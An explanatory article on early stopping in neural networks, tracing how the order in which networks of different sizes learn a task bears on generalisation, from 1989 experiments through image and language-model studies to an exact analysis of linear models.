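# Early stopping in neural networks: how the order of learning affects generalisation

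## What early stopping is, and the terms needed to explain it

Early stopping means ending a neural network's training before the network has fitted its training data as closely as it can. The person training the network usually sets some data aside, tracks the network's error on those data, and stops when that error no longer falls. This saves computing time and often produces a network that predicts better on new cases. Predictions can improve because of the order in which a network learns the different parts of its task.

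### Training as a path

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for "cat". It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Units that lie between the input and the output are hidden units. With one hidden layer of m units and a single output, the network computes

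f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

Here x is the input, wᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, aᵢ is the weight on its output, and σ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is the rectifier (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

The weights start at small random values, and gradient descent then improves them bit by bit. The training error L is often the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers, or labels. Its gradient ∇L is the direction in weight space along which L rises fastest, so each step moves all the weights a little the opposite way:

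w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η is a small positive number. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent), and practitioners measure training in epochs, where one epoch is one pass through the training set. Theorists often let the step size shrink towards zero, so that the weights change smoothly in continuous time t. The stopping time is the amount of training done before training ends, and it can be measured in steps, epochs or t.

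The network can make predictions after every training step, so one run produces a long series of functions, each slightly different from the one before. If the initial weights are small, the series starts close to the function that returns zero for every input. If training goes on long enough, the series ends near a minimum of the training error. Early stopping means using a function from between these two ends.

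### Training, validation and test data

Deciding where in the series to stop requires examples that were not used to compute the gradient. The data are usually divided into three sets: a training set for computing the gradient, a validation set for checking the error periodically and deciding when to stop, and a test set used only at the end to estimate the error on new cases.

The third set is needed because the validation error is not a good estimate of the error on new data, a point Sarle (2002) calls crucial in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, a guide for an internet discussion group. Suppose someone measures the validation error after each of 100 epochs and keeps the network from the best one. That network's validation error is low partly because the network is good and partly because it happened to make few mistakes on those particular examples, and this luck will not carry over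 to new data.

Typically, the training error keeps falling, while the error on new data falls at first, levels off and then rises. Morgan and Bourlard give an early and very clean example in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*. They scattered 64 points in a four-dimensional box and assigned them arbitrarily to 16 classes. They then shifted the points at random to make a training set, and did so again to make a test set. The network below had 128 hidden units and about ten weights for every number in the training inputs. Guessing would classify about 6% of the points correctly.

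| Passes through the training set | Correct on training data | Correct on new data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 26.9% |
| 2,000 | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| 5,000 | 47.2% | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.1% | 28.1% |

Morgan and Bourlard do not comment on the odd first row, where the network does better on the new data than on the training data. Between 5,000 and 10,000 passes, the network's score on the training data nearly doubled and its score on the new data fell by almost a third. We can tell from the table that 5,000 was the best of the four stopping times only because the run is already finished. For this reason, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, call the time of best generalisation an oracle quantity. Oracle stopping means stopping at the true minimum of the test error, which outside theory one can find only afterwards.

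Morgan and Bourlard published these results in 1989, and they had already been stopping their speech-recognition networks this way before they ran the simulation. They also tried a three-way data split, with the names "test" and "validation" swapped relative to today's usage. *Dynamic Behavior of Constrained Back-Propagation Networks*, from the same period, describes an experiment by Chauvin that also tracked generalisation against both training cycles and the number of hidden units. Many researchers then believed that a network with too many weights for its data would generalise badly, and one rule of thumb, "Uncle Bernie's Rule", was to have ten training examples per weight. Morgan and Bourlard's own speech results did not fit this rule well. With training stopped in time, going from 20 to 200 hidden units multiplied the weights by ten and lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. In 2001,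 Caruana, Lawrence and Giles explained this in *Overfitting in Neural Nets* by proposing that large networks pass through models like those that small networks learn.

### Capacity, noise and bias

The capacity of a network is the range of functions it can represent with some choice of weights. A network that can fit randomly chosen labels has high capacity. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard image networks fit random labels easily. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, still reached zero training error when random pixels replaced the images. A network trained on random labels does no better than chance on new data, because the labels are unrelated to the inputs.

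*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. If these networks could in effect represent only simple functions, classical theory would predict that their training error is close to their error on new data. With random labels, the error on new data must be high, so the training error should be high too, but it is almost zero. The networks' capacity is therefore large, yet the same networks do well on new images when trained on the true labels. Limits on capacity therefore cannot explain why they generalise.

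Overfitting is a fall in training error that comes with a rise in error on new data, as in the last row of the table. Some textbooks use the word more loosely. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* applies it whenever there is a large gap between the two errors. The narrower sense is the useful one for deciding when to stop, because the gap can widen while error on new data is still falling, when there is no reason to stop. Interpolation is the extreme case of fitting, in which the network reproduces every training label exactly, including wrong ones.

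Label noise is the part of the training labels that can't be predicted from the inputs. Two patients may have identical records, for instance, but one dies and the other lives. Sarle points out that noise depends on which inputs the network receives, so a better set of inputs can make some of it predictable. Researchers also add noise on purpose. For example, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks to tell 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs and mixed in 1,400 pictures of cars, each labelled cat or dog at random. A network can memorise the cars' labels, but this doesn't help it recognise cats.

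An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others. Infinitely many curves pass through two points, and a method that always draws the straight line has a bias towards lines. Without an inductive bias, a method would have no basis for predictions about new cases.

Explicit regularisation builds in a bias by adding a penalty to the training error, for instance on the squared size of the weights. Implicit regularisation is a bias that comes from the training procedure itself, without a penalty. For example, a toy problem might have two weights and the single requirement w₁ + w₂ = 2, which (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−5, 7) all satisfy. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from (0, 0), always changes both weights by the same amount, so it arrives at (1, 1) and can never reach the others. Montanari and Urbani (2025) note in *Dynamical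 Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* that training linear models generally ends at the solution closest to where it began.

The idea that something similar happens in real networks goes back at least to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014). Its experiments used small sets of images with 5% of the labels changed at random. Test error kept falling as the networks grew well past the size needed for zero training error. Most weight settings that fit such data perfectly would predict terribly, so the paper proposed that the optimisation avoids them.

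### Why a stopping rule is a bias

Early stopping is an inductive bias because it makes the set of functions that training can reach much smaller, although it adds no penalty and leaves the network and its capacity unchanged. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, each step with learning rate η moves the weights by at most ηG, so after T steps they lie within ηTG of where they started. A function that needs weights further away than that is out of reach at step T, even though the network could represent it and might have found it by step 10T.

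In linear regression, the restriction takes an exact form. Theory predicts that stopping gradient descent early acts like a quadratic penalty on the weights that depends on the data and fades as training continues. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this prediction as a test case for measuring implicit regularisation. Longer training therefore loosens the restriction, from allowing only the functions that training reaches early to allowing nearly any function.

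The bias from early stopping helps only to the extent that the functions a network can reach early in training are also the ones that predict well. If networks memorised wrong labels first and learned the general pattern afterwards, stopping early would give a worse network than training for longer. Whether the early functions predict well depends on how training proceeds on particular data, so we need theory or experiment to establish it.

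### The teacher-student set-up

The order of learning is hard to study with photographs because nobody can write down the true rule that connects pixels to "cat". Researchers therefore often make the rule themselves. In a teacher-student set-up, a fixed network, the teacher, produces the labels, and a second network, the student, learns from them.

Take a teacher with three hidden units:

y = 1·σ(u₁·x) + 0.5·σ(u₂·x) + 0.1·σ(u₃·x)

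The vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ have length one and point in different directions, and σ is the rectifier. The numbers 1, 0.5 and 0.1 are the strengths of the teacher units, meaning the sizes of their output weights. The student has the same form but six units, and its weights start small and random. The experimenter draws many random inputs, computes the teacher's label for each, and trains the student on the pairs by gradient descent.

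The method is useful because the experimenter knows from the start which solutions are correct. For example, three student units could copy u₁, u₂ and u₃, with outgoing weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1, while the other three contribute nothing to the output. Alternatively, two student units could both copy u₁ and split its outgoing weight into 0.7 and 0.3. During training, the experimenter can follow all eighteen pairings of a student unit with a teacher unit by computing their overlap, the normalised inner product of the two weight vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Specialisation is the stage at which individual student units come to match individual teacher units. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (Couto, Mourão and colleagues, 2025) uses the method because claims that are hard to validate elsewhere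 can be checked numerically and sometimes by calculation.

It also lets us calculate how much error comes from missing each part of the task. If the input coordinates are independent standard normal variables, a student that lacks only the strongest unit and has everything else right has a mean squared error of 0.5. The error is 0.125 if it lacks only the second unit and 0.005 if it lacks only the third. The third unit is real structure, but omitting it causes only a hundredth as much error as omitting the strongest.

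Even when we know the teacher, the student may not learn to match it. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance of a perfect match depends heavily on the teacher. Teachers whose units point in widely different directions are much easier to match than teachers whose units nearly coincide, and theorists who draw teachers at random tend to miss the difference. *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (Tian, 2019) reports experiments in which a student with exactly as many units as the teacher got stuck despite long training. This is one reason the student above has six units when three would be enough. There is also no guarantee that photographs are generated by anything like a small teacher with neatly graded strengths.

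Suppose we add label noise to the example, a random number on top of each of the teacher's outputs, and train the student repeatedly on a limited set of examples. Tian's theory suggests that the student matches the strong unit first and the weak one much later, and Tian offers this as a reason why early stopping could help. Once the student has learned the first two units, finding the third can reduce its error by at most 0.005. If the student also starts to fit the noise in that period, and this raises its error on new inputs by more than 0.005, training should have stopped after the second unit. If it fits the noise only after finding the third, or if fitting the noise does little damage, training should continue.

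Whether early stopping helps therefore depends on what a network learns early, what it learns late, and when the late learning does harm. Dive into Deep Learning gives the usual advice that early stopping is crucial when labels are noisy and helps little when they are clean. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's cats-and-dogs experiment fits this advice less well. Their smaller, shallower networks got worse while memorising the cars, but their larger, deeper ones predicted best after memorising every car.

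## Caruana, Lawrence and Giles: large networks pass through the models of small ones

Like Morgan and Bourlard, Martin and Pittman found that a large network could predict nearly as well as a small one. In 1991 they trained networks to read hand-printed letters and digits, and found "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting a network's capacity helped. Caruana and colleagues cite this as the earliest such report that they know of, and they offer two reasons for the result. Gradient descent uses a large network's spare capacity mainly where the data require it. Large networks also learn a task in much the same order as small ones, so early stopping can end training when a large network resembles a small one of the right size.

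### Fitting curves with too many weights

Their simplest experiment comes from an earlier paper by two of the three. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997), in *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, computed sin(x/3) at the whole numbers from 0 to 20 and added a random number between −0.25 and 0.25 to each value. They fitted polynomials and neural networks to these 21 points. A polynomial of order 2 was too stiff to follow the curve, but one of order 10 followed it well. The polynomial of order 20, with one coefficient for each point, fitted the data very closely but went badly wrong between the points.

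The networks had one input, one hidden layer and one output. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight, an outgoing weight and a constant, and the output also has a constant, so m hidden units give 3m + 1 weights. One hidden unit (4 weights) was too few and two (7 weights) were enough. Networks with 10 hidden units (31 weights) and 50 hidden units (151 weights) also gave good curves, although the 50-unit network had seven times as many weights as there were points.

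Each of these networks was trained for 100,000 updates without early stopping, while the learning rate fell steadily to zero. Caruana and colleagues count this as training to completion, so the experiment is evidence that gradient descent itself is biased towards smooth curves. This bias doesn't always prevent overfitting, since even a network with three hidden units overfitted when Lawrence and colleagues repeated the fit with only six points.

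The second curve has a gentle part and a wiggly part:

y = −cos(x) + noise, for 0 ≤ x < π

y = cos(3(x − π)) + noise, for π ≤ x ≤ 2π

Caruana and colleagues took 5 evenly spaced points from the gentle part and 15 from the wiggly part. A polynomial of order 6 fitted the gentle part well but could not follow the wiggles. One of order 10 followed the wiggles better but overfitted the gentle part. No polynomial did well on both, because its order applies to the whole curve. Networks with enough hidden units fitted both parts, and even one with 100 units did not noticeably overfit the five points in the gentle part. The paper calls overfitting local because a model can be too flexible in one region and too stiff in another. A single setting for the whole model, such as its size or a penalty on its weights, may not suit both regions.

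The good result depended on the training method. The paper compares plain gradient descent, which it calls backpropagation, with conjugate gradient, which combines the current gradient with the directions of earlier steps and usually reaches a low training error in far fewer steps. In ten trials with each method, on networks of 5 to 50 hidden units, conjugate gradient reached the lower training error but overfitted badly. Once a network was large enough to fit the wiggles, it often overfitted the gentle part as well, much as the polynomials had. Even the best network size for conjugate gradient was prone to this. The number of weights can't explain why conjugate gradient gave worse predictions, since both methods trained networks of the same sizes.

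In the 1997 paper, Lawrence and colleagues generated data with a teacher network that had 20 inputs and 10 hidden units. They trained student networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on this data, ten times for each size. Every student could in principle have reached zero training error, but none did. Students with 30 hidden units predicted best on average when there were 200 training examples, and students with 40 did when there were 2,000 or 20,000. In a smaller experiment, they paired each unit of a 5-unit teacher with the student unit that matched it best. Students with 15 and 25 units matched the teacher more closely than 5-unit students did, and their unpaired units contributed little to the output.

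Here extra units helped by making the search easier. With 2,000 examples, Lawrence and colleagues found that the larger networks' advantage shrank when they compared the best runs instead of the averages, and they expected it to disappear with enough random restarts. They also ran a small test on photographs of ten people, with five training images per person. The largest network had 18,210 weights, or 364 per training image, and the lowest error on both the training images and new ones. None of these runs used a validation set, so the 1997 results show that extra units can be harmless or useful, but not what early stopping adds.

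### Seven tasks, with early stopping

Caruana and colleagues then moved to seven larger problems. One was NETtalk, in which a network learns to pronounce English text. Two were parity problems, where the network must work out whether the number of ones in a string of 7 or 12 bits is odd. The others were controlling a simulated robot arm, two tasks using sonar readings from a robot that roamed the corridors of Carnegie Mellon University, and steering a car from camera images. They kept the training sets small, from 100 to 1,000 examples, to leave room for overfitting. The networks had one hidden layer of 2 to 800 units, or about 500 to 100,000 weights.

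Networks that were too large predicted worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven tasks, the two sonar tasks and the steering task. Even there, the difference between the best size and the largest was so small that it took many trials to detect. Making a network slightly too small hurt generalisation more than making it far too large. In most cases the researchers trained well past the point of best generalisation, so they also saw what happened without early stopping. On some tasks, including NETtalk, the small networks got considerably worse with further training, which means that keeping a network small did not reliably prevent overfitting.

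These results make a practical case for choosing a large network and stopping it early, but they don't explain why this works. If an 800-unit network learned differently from smaller ones, there would be no reason to expect it to match the best small network at any point in its training.

### The comparison of an 800-unit network with smaller ones

To find out what the networks had learned, Caruana and colleagues compared their outputs. Comparing weights would not have worked, because networks of different sizes have different numbers of weights, and two networks with quite different weights can compute the same function.

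They trained networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units on NETtalk, and saved each one at the epoch where it did best on a large test set. Then they trained a network with 800 hidden units. After every epoch t they ran it on test patterns and compared it with each saved network:

D(t, m) = Σ (f₈₀₀(x, t) − f*ₘ(x))²

Here f₈₀₀(x, t) is the output of the 800-unit network for pattern x after t epochs, f*ₘ(x) is the output of the saved network with m units, and the sum runs over the test patterns. D measures how far the outputs of the two networks differ and does not use the correct answers, so two bad networks with identical outputs have a D of zero.

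At the start of training, the 800-unit network was far from all six saved networks. It then approached them and later moved away again. Some approach was expected, since a network that becomes good must come to resemble other good networks. More interestingly, the 800-unit network was closest first to the saved 10-unit network, then to the 25-unit one, then to the 50-unit one, and so on in order of size.

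The paper reports differences of about 200 to 400 between models, and errors of about 1,600 against the correct answers. The scale is arbitrary, so only the ratio matters. Subtracting one network's output from another's cancels the correct answer and leaves the difference between their mistakes. If two networks each had an error of 1,600 and their mistakes were unrelated, the difference D between them would be about 1,600 + 1,600 = 3,200. The measured differences are between a sixteenth and an eighth of that, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.88 to 0.94 between the two networks' mistakes. Networks of very different sizes therefore made nearly the same mistakes.

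Caruana and colleagues conclude that using a large network does little harm to generalisation if training is stopped early. If 50 hidden units would be ideal for some task, an 800-unit network comes close during training to what the 50-unit network would have learned. If it then starts to overfit, its error on held-out data will rise. The networks should be judged by how close each comes to the true function at its best point in training, regardless of where it would end up much later.

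Their explanation for the order concerns the size of the weights. Training starts with small weights, and it takes many updates to make them large. The hidden units of the time had an S-shaped nonlinear function such as tanh, which is almost a straight line near zero: tanh(0.1) is 0.0997 and tanh(0.2) is 0.197, so doubling the input nearly doubles the output. Between 2 and 4, by contrast, the output hardly moves, from 0.96 to 0.999. A network with small weights therefore computes something close to a linear function, and only larger weights let it make sharp bends. Simple functions come first because the weights that complicated functions require take longer to grow. (For a linear model one can work out the link between short training and small weights exactly.)

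Two pieces of evidence support this. The networks trained with conjugate gradient, which were the ones that overfitted, usually had larger weights than those trained with plain gradient descent. Caruana and colleagues also cite a theorem of Peter Bartlett's for classification, under which the number of examples a network needs grows with the total size of its weights, not with how many there are. Neither is a direct test, since the two training methods differ in more than the size of the weights they produce. The argument also depends on the S-shaped function. Multiplying all the weights and the constant going into a rectifier by 0.01 shrinks its output a hundredfold but leaves its kink in the same place. Small weights therefore do not make a rectifier closer to linear, and networks with rectifiers need another explanation. One candidate is that they match a teacher network's strong units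 before its weak ones.

Caruana and colleagues also mention a 1993 experiment in which Andreas Weigend found that networks learn a problem's eigenvectors in sequence, beginning with the first. Eigenvectors here are, loosely, the independent patterns into which linear algebra splits a problem, ranked by strength. They treat this finding as a complement to their own. If large and small networks both learn the eigenvectors in this order, and learn each equally well, the large network must pass through stages like those of the small one. They point out that their own result does not need that assumption, because they compare the networks' outputs directly.

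### What the comparison leaves open

The paper reports how network size affected generalisation on all seven problems, but its evidence for the order of learning is one graph, a step-by-step comparison on NETtalk. All the networks had a single hidden layer. The abstract states the conclusion much more broadly, that nets learn "task subcomponents in similar sequence" regardless of size. The experiment compared whole networks using a single number and did not identify any subcomponents.

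It also compared the path of one network with the best points of six others. The 800-unit network passes near the best 50-unit network, but this does not show that they took the same route there. To find out, we would need to measure D between the two networks at many moments of both runs.

The networks also all learned from the same small set of examples, so none of them could learn a word pattern missing from that set. Some of the agreement between their mistakes must come from this, and would appear even if each network learned in its own order. The shared training set explains less well why the closest match moved steadily from the 10-unit network to larger ones.

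Choosing the best epoch on the test set is a smaller problem. This oracle stopping hardly matters for whether the networks resemble one another, but it makes excess size look less harmful than it would be in practice, because someone with a small validation set would sometimes stop at the wrong moment.

### Later tests on images

Nearly two decades later several groups returned to the question with much larger networks, and each of them again compared what the networks predict. The nearest to a repeat of the original design is by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. They asked how much of a network's success a simpler classifier can account for. With F for the network's prediction, L for the simpler classifier's prediction and Y for the true label, they defined

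μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

I(F; Y) is the mutual information between the network's prediction and the label, or how much one learns about the label from seeing the prediction. I(F; Y | L) is how much one learns about the label from the network's prediction when one already knows the simpler classifier's prediction. If μ equals I(F; Y), the network's prediction adds nothing to the simpler classifier's, which then accounts for all of the network's success.

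On several two-way classification tasks, a linear classifier accounted for almost all of the network's early progress. One task was to tell whether a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, belonged to the first five categories or the last five. When the network caught up with the linear classifier, that classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. An artificial classifier with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors would have explained 31%. The early network had therefore learned something specifically linear, which similar accuracy alone would not have shown.

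Nakkiran and colleagues then trained an 18-layer network on this task and compared it with networks of 2, 4 and 6 layers. Each shallow network explained nearly all of the deep network's performance for a while, and then its share stopped growing, starting with the shallowest network. The 6-layer network's share was 72%, against 40% for the random-error control. One would expect this pattern from the NETtalk graph, though the network here is much deeper. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the shallow networks were trained on labels assigned by the finished deep network, so they were simplified copies of it and had not learned the task independently. The 4-layer and 6-layer stages were also less distinct than the earlier ones.

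In this paper, the networks kept what they had learned in the linear phase all the way to zero training error, and test accuracy neither improved nor fell in the last phase of training. This somewhat weakens the case for early stopping.

Another approach is to follow individual examples. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of a network from different random starting weights and recorded, for each image and each epoch, what fraction of the copies classified it correctly. Nearly all copies were right on some images and nearly all were wrong on the others, and images moved from the second group to the first as training went on. If the copies had learned independently, then at 60% accuracy about 60% of them would have been right on a typical image. Averaging an image's fraction over all epochs gives a score for how early the networks learn it,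 and researchers can then correlate the scores from two kinds of network.

| Compared with | On | Correlation of the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 and more copies of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| VGG-19 and a cut-down VGG | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 |
| The cut-down VGG and a still smaller one | small mammals from CIFAR-100 | 0.82 |
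| The cut-down VGG and AdaBoost on pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |

The most informative comparison of a weak and a strong network is between AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet finished training with an error of 45% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and ResNet-50 with 24%. When Hacohen and colleagues compared them at equal accuracy, the two networks classified largely the same images correctly. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, and then learned others.

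The last row of the table shows that the shared training data alone do not fix the order of learning. AdaBoost, which adds up many weak classifiers (here linear ones) instead of using a neural network, learned the same photographs in a rather different order. Hacohen and colleagues also split the training images of another dataset into 60 separate parts, trained networks on each part, and found that the networks learned a common test set in almost the same order.

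The shared order disappeared in some of their other experiments. Networks that learned to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of random points did so in unrelated orders, as did networks trained on photographs with shuffled labels, although the latter reached 100% training accuracy. Networks apparently learn regular structure in a similar order but memorise arbitrary labels in different ways. That may be why the 800-unit network became less similar to all the saved ones late in training, though nobody checked this on NETtalk.

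The most extensive test is by Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser and starting weights, and saved about 150,000 snapshots. They described each snapshot by the probabilities it gave to the ten categories for all 50,000 training images. This description has 450,000 dimensions, but three dimensions were enough to capture 76% of the structure in the distances between the snapshots. The networks fit the easy images first and the confusing ones last, and the researchers suggest that this is why the networks stay so close together.

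Mao and colleagues' result on network size is the best support so far for the 2001 claim that large networks pass through the models of small ones. A residual network with 43.9 million weights followed nearly the same path during training as one with 0.3 million, and moved along it faster. They compared the two networks at points of equal progress, which removes the difference in speed and allows a direct comparison of the paths. The NETtalk experiment had not done this.

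However, the large network's median error on new images was 9.6%, against 17.6% for the small network, although both had fitted the training images almost perfectly. Stopping the large network when it most resembled the small one would have lost much of the benefit of its larger size.

The path still depended on architecture and, to a lesser degree, on the optimiser. Fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, followed a different path from convolutional ones, and the paths differed more on test images than on training images. Most of the snapshots that strayed far from the common path late in training came from Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Mao and colleagues speculate that this is related to Adam's poorer test results on images. Adam's behaviour here resembles that of conjugate gradient, though plain gradient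 descent with large batches also strayed from the common path early in training.

*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the path has few dimensions because the task does. It bases this on linear models, which follow similar paths and are easier to analyse. If this is right, networks of different sizes learn alike because there are few ways to learn the task. That would also explain why the networks in Hacohen and colleagues' experiments with random points did not learn alike.

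### Language models of different sizes

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, usually from billions of words, which is far more data than 1,000 NETtalk examples. Still, several recent studies have been able to compare how language models of different sizes develop, because some developers have published snapshots from the whole course of training.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 such snapshots from language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). They compared the probability each model gave to a word with statistics of the training text: how common the word is, and how often it follows the previous one, two, three or four words. Early in training, every model's predictions tracked word frequency. Later they tracked statistics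 over longer and longer stretches of text. The phases came in the same order at every size, and also in two kinds of model that don't use the transformer architecture, which most current language models use.

The small models' predictions came almost as close as the large models' to the statistics of longer stretches of text, but stayed closer to plain word frequency. This fits the idea that a small network resembles a large one stopped partway through training, but only roughly, because the small models kept changing.

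The timing of the phases is less regular than their order. In one family of models the larger ones generally went through the phases earlier, as the residual networks did on images, while in another family the smaller ones did. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which estimates how much individual training texts contribute at each stage, found that several transitions came later in smaller models.

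Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied tasks closer to what people want language models to do than word statistics are. They wrote 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, naming a country's capital and checking a simple inference, and recorded when each model first got 80% of a task right. The models had from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Within the OLMo-2 family, it was 0.72 between the 1-billion and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.93 between the 7-billion and 13-billion models.

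This agreement depends on how learning a task is defined. It fell substantially when Liu and colleagues noted when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score on a task. They argue that the fixed threshold is the better measure, because a weak model can reach a fraction of its own poor best without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but a fixed threshold also makes agreement easier to get, because every model learns hard tasks late and the tasks it never masters all go to the end of its list. The 0.81 most clearly shows that the same tasks are hard for different models.

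In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed three phases in how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At first a model names the country that appears more often in its training text. Then it tends to name the country in a particular position in the question, first or last, and only later compares the areas. The phases came in the same order in OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion model went through all three, but not every model reached every phase on every task.

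It is hard to describe this order as simple first and complicated later, because the models adopted the rule based on frequency before the rule of always naming the first country, which requires no knowledge of countries. The order seems to follow what helps the models predict the training text. Country names vary enormously in frequency, and larger countries tend to be mentioned more, so frequency is a fair guide to area.

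Chan and colleagues tested this by training models of a single size, 163 million parameters, on ordinary text mixed with varying amounts of correctly answered comparisons. With none or 0.01%, the models ended up relying on position and never learned to compare areas. With 0.1%, they went through all three phases. With 1%, the position phase disappeared, and the models went directly from relying on frequency to answering correctly.

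## Stopping gradient descent on a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Researchers can calculate the order in which it learns, whereas they have to find a neural network's order of learning by experiment. They can also calculate exactly when stopping early reduces the linear model's error and by how much. A linear model has no hidden units, however, so it can't show how a network builds features.

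### The error along one direction

Suppose the true rule is linear as well. Each label is w·x plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ², and there are n examples. Gradient descent starts from b = 0 and reduces the average squared error on those examples:

E(b) = (1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − b·xᵢ)²

The weights affect one another during training, because the inputs are usually correlated. Measuring the weights along different axes removes this complication. The covariance matrix of the inputs has a set of eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue L, the variance of the training inputs along that direction. (L no longer stands for the training error, which is now E.)

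From here on, let w and b be the true weight and the learned weight along one of these directions, and let b̂ be the weight there that fits the training examples best. If the steps are very small, gradient descent obeys

db/dt = L(b̂ − b)

The weight moves towards b̂ at a speed proportional to L and to the gap that remains. No other direction appears in the equation, so each direction learns as though the others did not exist. Starting from zero, the solution is

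b(t) = (1 − exp(−Lt)) b̂

Gradient descent with step size η multiplies the gap by 1 − ηL at each step, and k steps correspond roughly to time t = ηk.

The weight b̂ is not quite the true one, because the training labels contain noise. It equals w on average, but it varies from one training set to another with variance v = σ²/(nL). At time t the error b − w therefore has two parts. The model still lacks exp(−Lt) w of the true weight, and it has already absorbed a fraction 1 − exp(−Lt) of the mistake in b̂. Squaring the sum and averaging over the noise gives

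expected squared error = exp(−2Lt) w² + (1 − exp(−Lt))² v

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give this formula, summed over all directions, for any set of inputs. Training shrinks the w² term (the squared bias) and enlarges the v term (the variance). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to stop for that direction:

t* = ln(1 + w²/v) / L

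At that moment the weight has covered a fraction w²/(w² + v) of the way to b̂, and the error is w²v/(w² + v). Whenever the labels contain noise, this is smaller than v, the error after complete training, so some early stopping helps along a single direction. Stopping at the best time reduces the error by about 1% if w² is a hundred times v, and by half if the two are equal.

### One stopping time for two directions

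The same stopping time applies to every direction in a model. Suppose the training inputs vary a lot along one direction, the wide one (L = 1), and little along another, the narrow one (L = 0.05). Most of the target lies along the wide direction, where w² = 1, while w² is only 0.01 along the narrow one. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, v is 0.01 for the wide direction and 0.2 for the narrow one. The narrow direction has a larger v because the examples contain so little information about it.

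By the formula, the best time to stop is 4.6 for the wide direction and about 1 for the narrow one.

| Time t | Error, wide direction | Error, narrow direction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0100 | 1.0100 |
| 1 | 0.1393 | 0.0095 | 0.1489 |
| 3.3 | 0.0106 | 0.0118 | 0.0225 |
| 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.0148 | 0.0247 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0346 | 0.0446 |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.1686 | 0.1786 |
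| Convergence | 0.0100 | 0.2000 | 0.2100 |

The total falls from 1.01 to about 0.025 at t = 4.6, then rises to 0.21 if training runs to the end (the entries are rounded). The training error falls the whole time. Almost all the late increase in the total comes from the narrow direction, where the squared noise in b̂ is on average twenty times the squared signal.

The best single stopping time is about 3.3, between the best times for the two directions. Stopping each direction at its own best time would reduce the total error to 0.019, which is only slightly lower. With more directions, a single stopping time can be harder to choose. If a wide direction contains only noise and a narrow one contains a strong signal, the total error can rise while the model fits the noise and then fall again as it fits the signal. A small change in the data may then move the best stopping time from one dip in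 the error curve to the other.

The table gives errors in the weights. These equal the errors in the predictions if new inputs vary equally along both directions, with variance 1, and the training inputs just happened to vary little along the narrow one. If new inputs vary as little along the narrow direction as the training inputs do, an error in that weight adds only a twentieth as much to the prediction error. The prediction error is then about 0.011 at its lowest and 0.02 at convergence, so training to the end roughly doubles it instead of multiplying it by nine.

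### What sets the speed

In a linear model, the fraction of a weight learned by time t is 1 − exp(−Lt), which depends on the variance of the data along that weight's direction and not on the strength of the target there. A large weight grows faster than a small one in absolute terms, but it also has further to grow, so if the data have equal variance along both directions, the two weights reach half their final values at the same time. This differs from Tian's explanation of early stopping, in which a network matches the strong parts of the target before the weak ones.

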